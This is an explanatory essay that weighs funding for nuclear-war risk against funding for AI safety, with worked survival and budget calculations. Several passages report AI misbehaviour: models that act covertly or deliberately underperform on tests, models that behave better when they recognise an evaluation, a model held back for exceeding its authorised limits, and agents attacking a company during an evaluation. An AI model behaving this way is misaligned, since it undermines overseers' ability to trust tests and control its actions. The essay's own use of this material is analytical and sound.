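The project paper predicts that most of the military effects of AI will come through training, doctrine and routine, regardless of which model an army buys. A useful measure would therefore have to change how armed forces work, which is harder than signing a statement. The technology's commercial origin may help, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public. An agreement could refer to them without either side opening a classified programme.

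China and the United States would have to accept any such measure first, because they lead in AI. Some measures would also need the agreement of the other nuclear powers. Chinese officials have their own ideas about how to reduce nuclear risk, so a proposal written only for American readers would probably fail. States also like to keep their options open while a technology is new.

Foundations don't make any of these decisions. Longview says its nuclear grants fund proposals that are ready when a political opening comes, unofficial talks that continue when diplomacy stops, and training for experts who may later work in government. Most of this work will have no visible result in most years. Its value depends on whether an opening comes while the proposal is still relevant. A donor who expects AGI in 2030 has less time for that to happen than one who expects it in 2050.

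### A measured gain in alignment

Alignment researchers can at least measure some of the behaviour they are trying to change. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting. Covert behaviour included secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test.

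They then tested the models on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks. The rate of covert behaviour fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction in each.

However, the models often recognised that they were being tested. A model acted covertly less often when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more often when they made it less aware. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better because they recognised a test. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 4 percent of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4 percent, but its rate in ordinary work, where it saw no sign of a test, would be 4 percent.

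A year later, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a much more capable model, in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This shows that a developer with far more money than any foundation had not solved a problem closely related to the one the 2025 training addressed. It does not show that the 2025 training failed, because the model and the behaviour were different.

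The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that a test can change what a company does, even at some cost to the company. That is a reason to spend on better tests, especially ones that models cannot recognise as tests. AI agents are also less able to take over this work than to take over the search for training methods. Outside groups can contribute even if they are small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists Apollo Research with only 19 staff. But the decision was OpenAI's own, and a test does little good if the company ignores the result.

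A donor comparing the two fields has expert estimates of how nuclear policies would change the probability of catastrophe, but no measurements of the effect. AI safety researchers have measured a change in models' behaviour, but it is unclear how much that lowers the probability of catastrophe. A thirtyfold fall in covert behaviour by today's models could mean a large cut in the risk from superintelligence, or almost none if later models learn to tell tests from real work.

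### Which field is neglected

In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats. They call superintelligence uniquely pressing because a significant fraction of the world's economy goes into making AI more capable, whereas investors do not spend tens of billions of dollars on deadlier viruses and private companies do not compete to build bigger nuclear weapons. They also argue that AI brings wealth and power until it crosses some unknown threshold and kills everyone, and compare it to power plants that earn more as their uranium becomes more enriched, until at some unknown level they ignite the atmosphere.

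Heavy spending on AI development is a good reason to expect the danger to grow quickly. It is a weaker reason to expect much from the next dollar of safety research, because it also shortens the time that research has to succeed. If anything, it favours political work to slow development. Governments also spend heavily on nuclear weapons, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks, though arsenals change much more slowly than AI models do.

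Advocates of nuclear work use "neglect" differently, to say that their field has lost its funders while the danger has grown. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger*, in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, reported that less than 1 percent of a year's peace and security grants went to nuclear issues. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear programme, told Axios that people might look back on the new Carnegie consortium as the moment the field revived (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

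Funders can leave a field because they have found that their money achieves little. Persbo and Seyle, who work at one of the consortium's members, quote Mitchel Wallerstein, a former MacArthur vice-president, as saying that many analysts doubted private support had done much to end the Cold War. They also fault their own colleagues for making alarmist predictions when the war in Ukraine began, and for failing to adapt as donors asked for evidence of results.

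MacArthur's reasons for leaving the nuclear field are weaker evidence against nuclear work than the departure itself suggests. Its goal was to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the board saw "no longer a line of sight" to that goal, but also found significant evidence that its grantees had made a difference. Missing such an ambitious goal after ten years is little evidence against funding more modest work, such as a better hotline.

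The loss of funders probably means that good nuclear projects worth a few million dollars are going without money, but that does not settle the comparison with AI. On Ord's figures, the existential risk from AI is a hundred times that from nuclear war, which is a much larger gap than the threefold difference in funding. To put nuclear work first, someone who accepts those figures would also need to think that nuclear projects remove a much larger share of their risk per dollar than AI projects do. That advantage could be much smaller if they also give weight to the billions of people a nuclear war could kill, whether or not humanity recovered.

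### Skills

An arms-control lawyer and a machine-learning researcher could agree on every probability and still both be right to stay in their own fields. Suppose that a year of skilled work on AI safety does three times as much good as a year of skilled work on nuclear risk. Suppose also that the lawyer would be a tenth as useful as a trained researcher in an alignment laboratory, and the researcher a fifth as useful as a specialist in arms control.

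If a skilled year of nuclear work is worth 1 unit of good and a skilled year of alignment research is worth 3, the lawyer does 1 unit a year in arms control and 0.3 in alignment research. The researcher does 3 units in alignment research and 0.2 in arms control. Both should stay where they are, even if nuclear work were instead worth three times as much as alignment research. The researcher would have reason to move only if nuclear work were worth more than five times as much.

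Retraining could narrow the gap, but two years of study would use up 40 percent of a five-year transition, compared with 8 percent of a 25-year one.

AI policy and governance are a better option for the lawyer than alignment research. Nearly half of the people counted as working in AI safety do policy, governance or advocacy, and an agreement on AI needs definitions, inspection rights and reporting thresholds, much as an arms treaty does. If an experienced specialist's year in that work were also worth 3, and the lawyer were 80 percent as useful, the lawyer's year would be worth 2.4. The researcher could make an equivalent move into government, testing the AI that armed forces use for intelligence or early warning. Longview pays to prepare technically trained people for such posts.

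Nuclear policy seems to be shorter of money than of people with proposals, since there were nearly 500 applications for 12 grants. A lawyer who needed one of those grants would partly displace another applicant, while one with a university or government salary would add to what the field can do.

Money is easier to move between fields than skill. A machine-learning researcher who thinks nuclear work is underfunded can stay in alignment and donate part of their salary to nuclear work. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* says that most promising nuclear projects need more than a single funder can provide, so a donation of that size would probably do more through a pooled fund than as a separate grant.

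## Measures that lower one risk and raise the other

A grant for alignment research barely changes the risk of nuclear war, but some other ways of making AI safer would change it a great deal. Governments could, for example, bomb forbidden data centres or delay superintelligence for ten years. Someone who judged such measures only by their effect on AI would overlook the added risk of nuclear war.

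### Using force to stop AI

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce advanced AI models, in a *TIME* article titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He asked governments to state openly that preventing human extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wanted allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange if that would reduce the risk of large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in Futurism). That country might respond to a strike in a way that led to nuclear war.

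Yudkowsky's ranking leaves open how much nuclear risk is worth accepting. Suppose an airstrike has a 5 percent chance of leading to full-scale nuclear war. If humanity would never recover from 10 percent of such wars, the strike adds 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, so it has to lower the existential risk from AI by more than that. The required reduction is larger for someone who counts only people alive today. If the war would kill 5 billion people, as Shulman and Thornley assume, the strike would cause 250 million deaths in expectation. To save that many people, it would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 3 percentage points.

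Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence means almost certain doom, so by Yudkowsky's estimate a strike that prevented superintelligence would easily pass both tests. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent has more reason to ask what the strike would achieve. If the bombed country rebuilt within a year, and researchers used that year to cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.6 percent, the strike would fail both tests.

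#### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a strategy based on the threat of sabotage. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they call it, a state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack.

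The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would first need to spy on its rival to learn how far the rival had got. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it could then launch cyberattacks, corrupt the training of the rival's models and, in extreme cases, destroy data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These are only partly comparable, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea had far fewer than China has.

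Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states are already approaching mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and that it could be stable. They recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out, because governments restrain their own projects. That leaves more time for alignment research, and no country gains the kind of lead that might provoke a preventive war. MAIM would then lower both risks.

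Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call such threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage can be a proportionate defence. Few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but defenders of deterrence expect that to change, since mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too.

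Other critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective, because AI development has no clear red line and rivals can see little of it. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the same objection in *Refining MAIM* and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

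Unclear red lines could lead to many mistaken attacks. Suppose a government watches 20 large AI projects in a rival country, and one of them has crossed the line. Its spies have an 80 percent chance of flagging that project and a 10 percent chance of flagging each of the harmless ones. On average, they will flag 2.7 projects, of which 1.9 will be harmless.

Wildeford adds that victims would struggle to tell who had attacked them. A government whose training run failed might blame the wrong country, or mistake an accident for sabotage. MAIM also puts states under more time pressure than nuclear deterrence does, because they have to attack a project before it succeeds. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, MAIM's proponents see the risk of uncontrollable escalation as part of what deters states. Safeguards that made sabotage less likely to lead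 to war could therefore weaken the deterrent.

Researchers at RAND have proposed less aggressive alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt. They hope this would deter conflict without slowing American progress. But a data centre that can survive sabotage is also harder for outsiders to stop if its owners are training a dangerous system, so this approach could reduce the risk of war while increasing the risk from misalignment.

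### What a year of delay costs

Governments and companies could also slow AI without attacking anyone, but people would then live longer with today's nuclear arsenals before superintelligence could help. With the illustrative 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war, and a 10 percent chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe, each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of existential risk, and a decade adds about 1 point. This assumes that superintelligence would eventually end the danger of nuclear war. If it would not, delay would not add to the nuclear risk, because the yearly risk would be the same with or without superintelligence.

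Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this cost against the benefit of safety research. In the model, h is the yearly chance of catastrophe while waiting, and s is the chance that a launch would go well. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it would raise s by a proportion greater than h, and the best time to launch is when that proportion equals h. If h is 0.1 percent and s is 90 percent, a year's delay breaks even when it raises s by only about 0.09 percentage points.

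The model also implies that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a riskier launch than would be best for humanity. Better safety techniques could persuade them to launch sooner, so spreading those techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

#### The calls to slow down in 2026

Several groups asked for more time in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The same month, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

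In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much from models that could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any serious degree. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight. His view also changed because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July.

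On the illustrative figures, Amodei's extra year or two would add 0.1 to 0.2 points of existential risk from nuclear war. If alignment research cut the AI risk by a fifth each year, a two-year delay would lower that risk from 10 to 6.4 percent and raise the chance of surviving both dangers from 90 to about 93.4 percent. Tripling the yearly chance of nuclear war would reduce that gain by only about 0.4 points. But if two years of research lowered the AI risk only from 10 to 9.9 percent, the delay would do slightly more harm than good.

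The delays companies have adopted are much shorter. Amodei announced in November, in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The company also promised not to use any new frontier model to improve its successors' capabilities for the first 14 days after training. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separated the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, he argues, the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks.

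Nuclear risk is a weak objection to delays this short, since 12 weeks would add about 0.02 points to that risk. It is a stronger objection to a ten-year delay, whose supporters need to show that they would use the time well.

The comparison changes when deaths are counted, not just existential risk. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, a 1 percent yearly risk of war means 50 million expected deaths a year. To offset them, a year of delay has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, six times the existential risk from nuclear war in that year. A two-year delay would still save lives in expectation if research cut the AI risk from 10 to 6.4 percent. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 6 points.

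### The case for speed

Bostrom argues for moving fairly quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. His simplest model asks whether people alive today would live longer, on average, if developers launched superintelligence at once or never. Without it, he assumes, they have 40 more years. With it, new medicine might keep their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives the longer expected life when

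(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

When Bostrom's models allow for safety research before a launch, the best choice is usually to wait for months or a few years. He summarises the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system instead of weaker ones.

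That pause might come when relations between nuclear powers are tense. Bostrom acknowledges that systems close to AGI could raise the stakes enough to trigger a major war, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. In one version of his model, the yearly death rate doubles during the pause, from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20. If a nuclear war would kill five-eighths of humanity, the increase equals a 4 percent yearly chance of one. The best pauses become only modestly shorter. So the nuclear danger would have to be very high to rule out a brief pause for safety, even in a model that favours speed.

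Bostrom's conclusions depend on counting only people who already exist. In 2003, he found that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay lowers existential risk. When he posted the new paper online, he said that he had left future generations for possible later work and that other important factors would also affect the best timing. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nonetheless calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent.

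Arturo Macías, writing soon after the release of ChatGPT, argued for developing AGI quickly to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He argued that financial, environmental and political crises all raise the chance of war, and that an accident or political failure will eventually lead to nuclear war if the yearly risk does not fall. He saw two ways to lower that risk. One was for trade, education and democracy to gradually make countries less inclined to fight, but he thought the return of autocracy in Russia and China had shown how easily such progress could reverse. The other was new technology, above all AGI. He argued that a superhuman intelligence could find better political solutions than people can and would have no national interest of its own, and that countries that followed its advice would gain a decisive advantage over those that did not.

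Macías is right that a constant yearly risk eventually adds up to near certainty, but that can take a long time. At 1 percent a year, humanity has an even chance of avoiding nuclear war for 69 years. He also doubted that AGI was close, so he was recommending rushing to build something that might not help for decades. His argument assumes that rival governments would obey the AI and that the AI would not itself be dangerous. He did not deny that AGI carried serious risks, but thought humanity was already close enough to destruction to justify a reckless gamble.

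One reader replied that AI was probably more dangerous than nuclear war, both to his own chances of dying of old age and to humanity's long-term future. He said he would gladly accept another decade of nuclear risk in exchange for more alignment research during a pause. Using the illustrative figures, this trade would improve humanity's long-term prospects if the research lowered AI risk by more than about 1 percentage point. The research would have to lower AI risk by much more to improve his own chances of survival, because he could die in a nuclear war that humanity survives.

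### How a pause could make war more likely

These calculations assume that a delay leaves the yearly chance of nuclear war unchanged, but a badly designed pause could raise it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Some countries might cheat, for example, or accuse others of cheating. If the pause exempted national security, research might move from companies to armed forces, which would focus more on destructive uses.

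Cheating would be tempting because leads in AI are short. Suppose two countries agree to pause AI development for three years, and one of them is six months behind. If that country secretly continues at half its old pace, it will make 18 months of progress and end the pause a year ahead. A rival that feared this might start its own secret programme or attack a suspicious data centre.

Even if everyone obeyed a pause, its end could be dangerous. Factories would go on making chips, and researchers might go on improving algorithms. If the computing power available for AI doubled every year, developers could use eight times as much when a three-year pause ended as when it began. Several years of change in the balance of power might then happen in months, and such a sudden shift makes preventive war attractive. The weaker side would also know in advance when the pause would end. Governments could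 reduce this problem by limiting computing power itself and relaxing the limit gradually. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal included a ceiling on computing power that would fall over time to offset better algorithms.

A slowdown can also look like an attempt to hold a rival back. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and that he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A larger American lead would give American companies more room to be careful, but it would also give Chinese leaders more reason to fear losing, and perhaps more reason to take risks over Taiwan's chip factories. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, recounts that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's September proposal as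 a way to preserve American dominance, and that President Trump rejected the proposal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei repeated that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi says he thinks the American lead is large enough to make that danger manageable. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country.

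### Racing raises both risks

Racing leaves developers less time for alignment and gives rivals more reason to fear sudden defeat. People who favour racing usually accept these dangers because they think they would otherwise lose. They also point out that alignment researchers learn more from more capable systems, so slowing AI would slow some safety research too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both race. In their example, each side's payoff is 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

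The dangers of racing could change this calculation. Suppose any race lowers both sides' payoffs by 1.5 because it makes war and misalignment more likely. A country that raced alone would then get 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. If its rival raced, it would still do better by racing too, getting 0.5 instead of −1.5. Each country would therefore want to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

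In Tan's model of premature deployment, by contrast, the expected catastrophe did not affect the choice, because the rival was going to deploy anyway. Whether fear of disaster restrains a country therefore depends on whether holding back could prevent the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible and that governments can influence whether their rivals race, mainly through cooperation.

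### Measures that may lower both risks

A promise to share power can reassure a rival. If the promise is credible, it weakens the motive for preventive war and gives both sides less reason to rush. To be credible, it requires arrangements that the winner could not easily undo, such as divided control of computing power.

A crisis channel is more modest but easier to set up. It could stop a false alarm or a mistaken boarding from becoming a war. If governments also used it to report AI systems that had escaped control, as the United States and China plan to do, each government could learn from the other's accidents. It would lower the risk from misaligned superintelligence only slightly, because a warning about an escaped system does little good if nobody can stop the system.

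Verified limits on AI development could reduce both risks much more, because they would give researchers time and assure each government that its rival was not pulling ahead in secret. But they are much harder to arrange. According to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic believes that well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had. In their RAND volume, Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI. One of their alternatives is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification methods before anyone needs them.

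Any limit also needs a response to violations. If the agreed response is an airstrike, the limit brings back the nuclear risk that Yudkowsky was willing to accept. The other parties could instead respond by resuming their own work, which would be less likely to start a war but would work only if inspectors caught the violation early.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each measure would affect the two risks.

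| Measure | Risk of nuclear war | Risk from misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or airstrikes against AI projects | Raises it, especially if red lines are unclear | Lowers it if the attacks buy enough time for safety research |
| Making data centres harder to sabotage | Lowers it | May raise it, because dangerous projects become harder to stop |
| Slowing AI by a year or two | Adds about 0.1 points of existential risk a year | Lowers it if researchers use the time well |
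| A temporary pause without verification | May raise it, through cheating and a sudden restart | Uncertain |
| Racing to AGI | Raises it | Raises it |
| Credible promises to share power | Lowers it | Lowers it, by reducing the pressure to race |
| Crisis channels | Lowers it | Lowers it slightly |
| Verified limits on AI development | Probably lowers it, unless governments enforce them by force | Lowers it |

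## Dividing a budget: a worked calculation

Most grants for alignment research or nuclear diplomacy lower one risk and barely affect the other. A funder can compare such grants by estimating how much each would raise the chance that humanity comes through both dangers.

### The chance of coming through both

Let n be the existential risk from nuclear war during the transition period. Let a be the existential risk from misaligned AI, assuming that a nuclear war has not already destroyed humanity's prospects. The chance of coming through both is

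S = (1 − n)(1 − a).

If n is 0.5 percent and a is 10 percent, S is 0.995 × 0.9, or 89.55 percent.

Cutting n by 0.1 percentage points would raise S by 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09 points. Cutting a by the same amount would raise S by 0.1 × 0.995, or just under 0.1 points. In general, each point cut from n raises S by 1 − a points, and each point cut from a raises it by 1 − n points. The gain is smaller than the cut because the other danger may destroy humanity anyway. Here, cutting a raises S about 11 percent more than cutting n by the same amount, because AI is much more likely than nuclear war to destroy humanity.

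The order in which the two factors are multiplied doesn't change S, so nuclear war doesn't get priority just because it would come first. Alignment research is wasted if a nuclear war ends civilisation first, and avoiding the war does equally little for humanity's long-term prospects if a misaligned superintelligence then takes over.

### Two arguments about timing

Timing can still matter indirectly. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues for favouring dangers that might come early, because more people will work on the later ones. People who start ten years from now can help with a danger that strikes in thirty years, but not with one that strikes in three. If extra work has diminishing returns, an hour achieves more on the danger that will receive less work in total.

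He applied this to AI safety, comparing AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. In his model, the value of work on a problem is the chance of facing it times the relevance of today's work, divided by the total resources the problem will receive before its deadline. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and late AI would receive ten times the resources. The product is 3.3, so direct work on early AI was about three times as valuable as direct work on late AI.

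In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable. Only five to eight people supplied each estimate, and Cotton-Barratt warns that switching from one person's numbers to another's could reverse the result.

He favours work on early dangers because they will receive fewer resources and because it is easier to tell now what will help against them. A funder whose calculation already divides by spending has accounted for the first reason and should not favour nuclear war again for it. The second reason could still favour nuclear work if today's nuclear projects are better targeted than today's alignment research.

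The second argument is about what survivors gain. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) starts from a model in which each century of human existence has value v and existential risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 999 if it is 0.1 percent. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v however high r is, because when later risk is high, people saved now will probably not last long.

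The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a low level, and let V be the value of a future at that low level. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹fV.

Suppose r is 20 percent during the dangerous period and the risk afterward is 0.1 percent a century. A project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries of human existence if the danger lasts one century, about 2.8 if it lasts ten, and a tenth of a century if it never ends. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis of a short dangerous period is probably false. People who expect aligned superintelligence to end the other dangers are assuming that the period will be very short.

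Faster growth in the value of each century raises the value of cutting risk less than one might expect. In one version of the model in *High risk, low reward*, the value of each century grows with the square of time. A one-tenth cut in risk is then worth 4.5 centuries like the present one if the risk is 20 percent a century, but almost 50,000 if it is 0.2 percent. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same family of models to risks that change in more complicated ways.

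For a funder choosing between work on nuclear war and work on AI, the survival formula already includes part of this objection. If a were 90 percent, taking a point off n would add only 0.1 points to the chance of survival. Dangers that come after the transition make surviving it less valuable, but this lowers the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change. Thorstad's objection is a much stronger reason to consider spending the money on something else, such as reducing poverty, than to move it from one of these fields to the other.

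### Adding diminishing returns

The funder also needs to know what a point of risk reduction costs. A simple assumption is that raising a field's spending by 1 percent cuts its risk by k percent of that risk's present size. The next dollar then cuts a risk in proportion to its size divided by present spending, which is kn/Bₙ for nuclear war and ka/Bₐ for AI, where Bₙ and Bₐ are the two fields' budgets. Multiplying each cut by what it adds to survival, and assuming that k is the same in both fields, gives the value of the next AI dollar relative to the next nuclear dollar:

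R = [a/(1 − a)] ÷ [n/(1 − n)] × (Bₙ/Bₐ).

This example uses made-up budgets of $50 million for nuclear work and $500 million for AI work, and sets k to 0.1. Another $1 million would raise nuclear spending by 2 percent, which would cut n by 0.2 percent, or 0.001 percentage points, and raise S by 0.0009 points. The same $1 million would raise AI spending by only 0.2 percent, but it would cut a by 0.002 points and raise S by just under 0.002. Spending it on AI work would therefore raise S about 2.2 times as much, because the AI risk is twenty times as large while the AI budget is only ten times as large.

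With these budgets, the two kinds of work are equally good when n is about 1.1 percent. If n is 2 percent, nuclear work is about 1.8 times as good.

That ratio applies only to the next dollar, so a large funder should not automatically put everything into the better field. Suppose n is 2 percent and the funder has $100 million. The first $42 million should go to nuclear work, which would bring that field to $92 million and make the next dollar equally good in either. To keep it equally good, the funder should then give $9 million of the remaining $58 million to nuclear work and $49 million to AI. The total split is almost even, with $51 million for nuclear work and $49 million for AI. If n is 0.5 percent, the whole $100 million should go to AI, because the next dollar would not do as much good in nuclear work until AI spending passed $1.1 billion.

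The assumption about returns has some support. Cotton-Barratt argued in an earlier series of posts that progress in a field with many different problems tends to rise with the logarithm of the resources spent, because people solve the easiest problems first. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has grown roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially. He expects the rule to break down in very new fields, where returns may be higher, and in nearly exhausted ones, where they may be lower.

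He also cites a study of scientific contributors in which a square-root rule fit new fields better. If the next dollar's effect fell only with the square root of spending in both fields, the large AI budget would matter less, and AI work would be about 7 times as good instead of 2.2 times.

Using the same k for both fields is harder to defend. Cotton-Barratt gives one reason to expect little difference in k when nobody knows how hard a problem is. If one problem's difficulty could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude, and another's within three, the ratio would change by at most a factor of two. But nuclear diplomats know a good deal about what makes their problem hard. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* also argues that diminishing returns do not guarantee that a field with little money is a good place for more, since the field may be small because its best projects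 are poor.

### Using actual budgets

Private funding for nuclear work is about $30 million a year, and AI safety work outside companies and governments costs about $86 million, assuming $100,000 per person. With these figures and the original risks, AI work is 7.7 times as good as nuclear work, and the two are equal only when n reaches 3.7 percent. The made-up budgets favoured nuclear work because they gave AI safety ten times as much funding, when the real ratio is probably closer to three.

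Several adjustments reduce AI safety's advantage. The number of people in the field grew by about 40 percent a year between 2022 and 2025. If spending grows at that rate while nuclear spending stays flat, AI safety will receive about $940 million over five years and nuclear work about $150 million, and AI work will be 3.5 times as good as nuclear work. Cheap AI labour would further lower the value of today's research wherever AI can replace people.

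Nuclear wars that humanity survives also matter. Suppose the chance of a nuclear war is 4.9 percent, a tenth of such wars are existential, and the rest raise the later AI risk from 10 to 15 percent. Preventing nuclear war is then worth as much as if n were about 0.73 percent, and AI work would be 5.2 times as good as nuclear work instead of 7.7 times.

The value of k could differ more than any of these inputs. The experts in Williams and colleagues' survey expected that spending $500 million on a crisis communications network would cut nuclear risk by about 2.5 percent. Private nuclear spending at its 2021 level would come to about $570 million over the survey's 21 years, so their answers imply a k of about 0.04, though Williams and colleagues warned against using the survey this way. AI work would match that with a k of only 0.005, meaning that doubling the money for AI safety would cut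 AI risk by about 0.4 percent in relative terms. Someone who thinks alignment research is nearly useless could doubt even that.

### Estimates of the AI risk

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Depending on the question's wording, 37.8 to 51.4 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

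Aaron Scher of MIRI put the survey's median at about 10 percent in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He may have meant another question or a later round, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions that the group ran the survey again in 2024.

Ten percent also became a common figure among staff at AI companies in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). This was his personal view, and he considers the risk from current models low (Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

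Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The agreement on 10 percent is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, also because these people know one another's views and 10 percent is a convenient way to call a risk serious but not the most likely outcome. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be open to proof or disproof.

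Estimates depend on who is asked. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a February 2026 poll of 59 people at a meeting on existential risk. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, with individual answers from 5 to 95 percent. People who expect a low risk seldom make a career of reducing it, and some readers objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views. The median answer from the audience at the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* was higher, between 40 and 60 percent.

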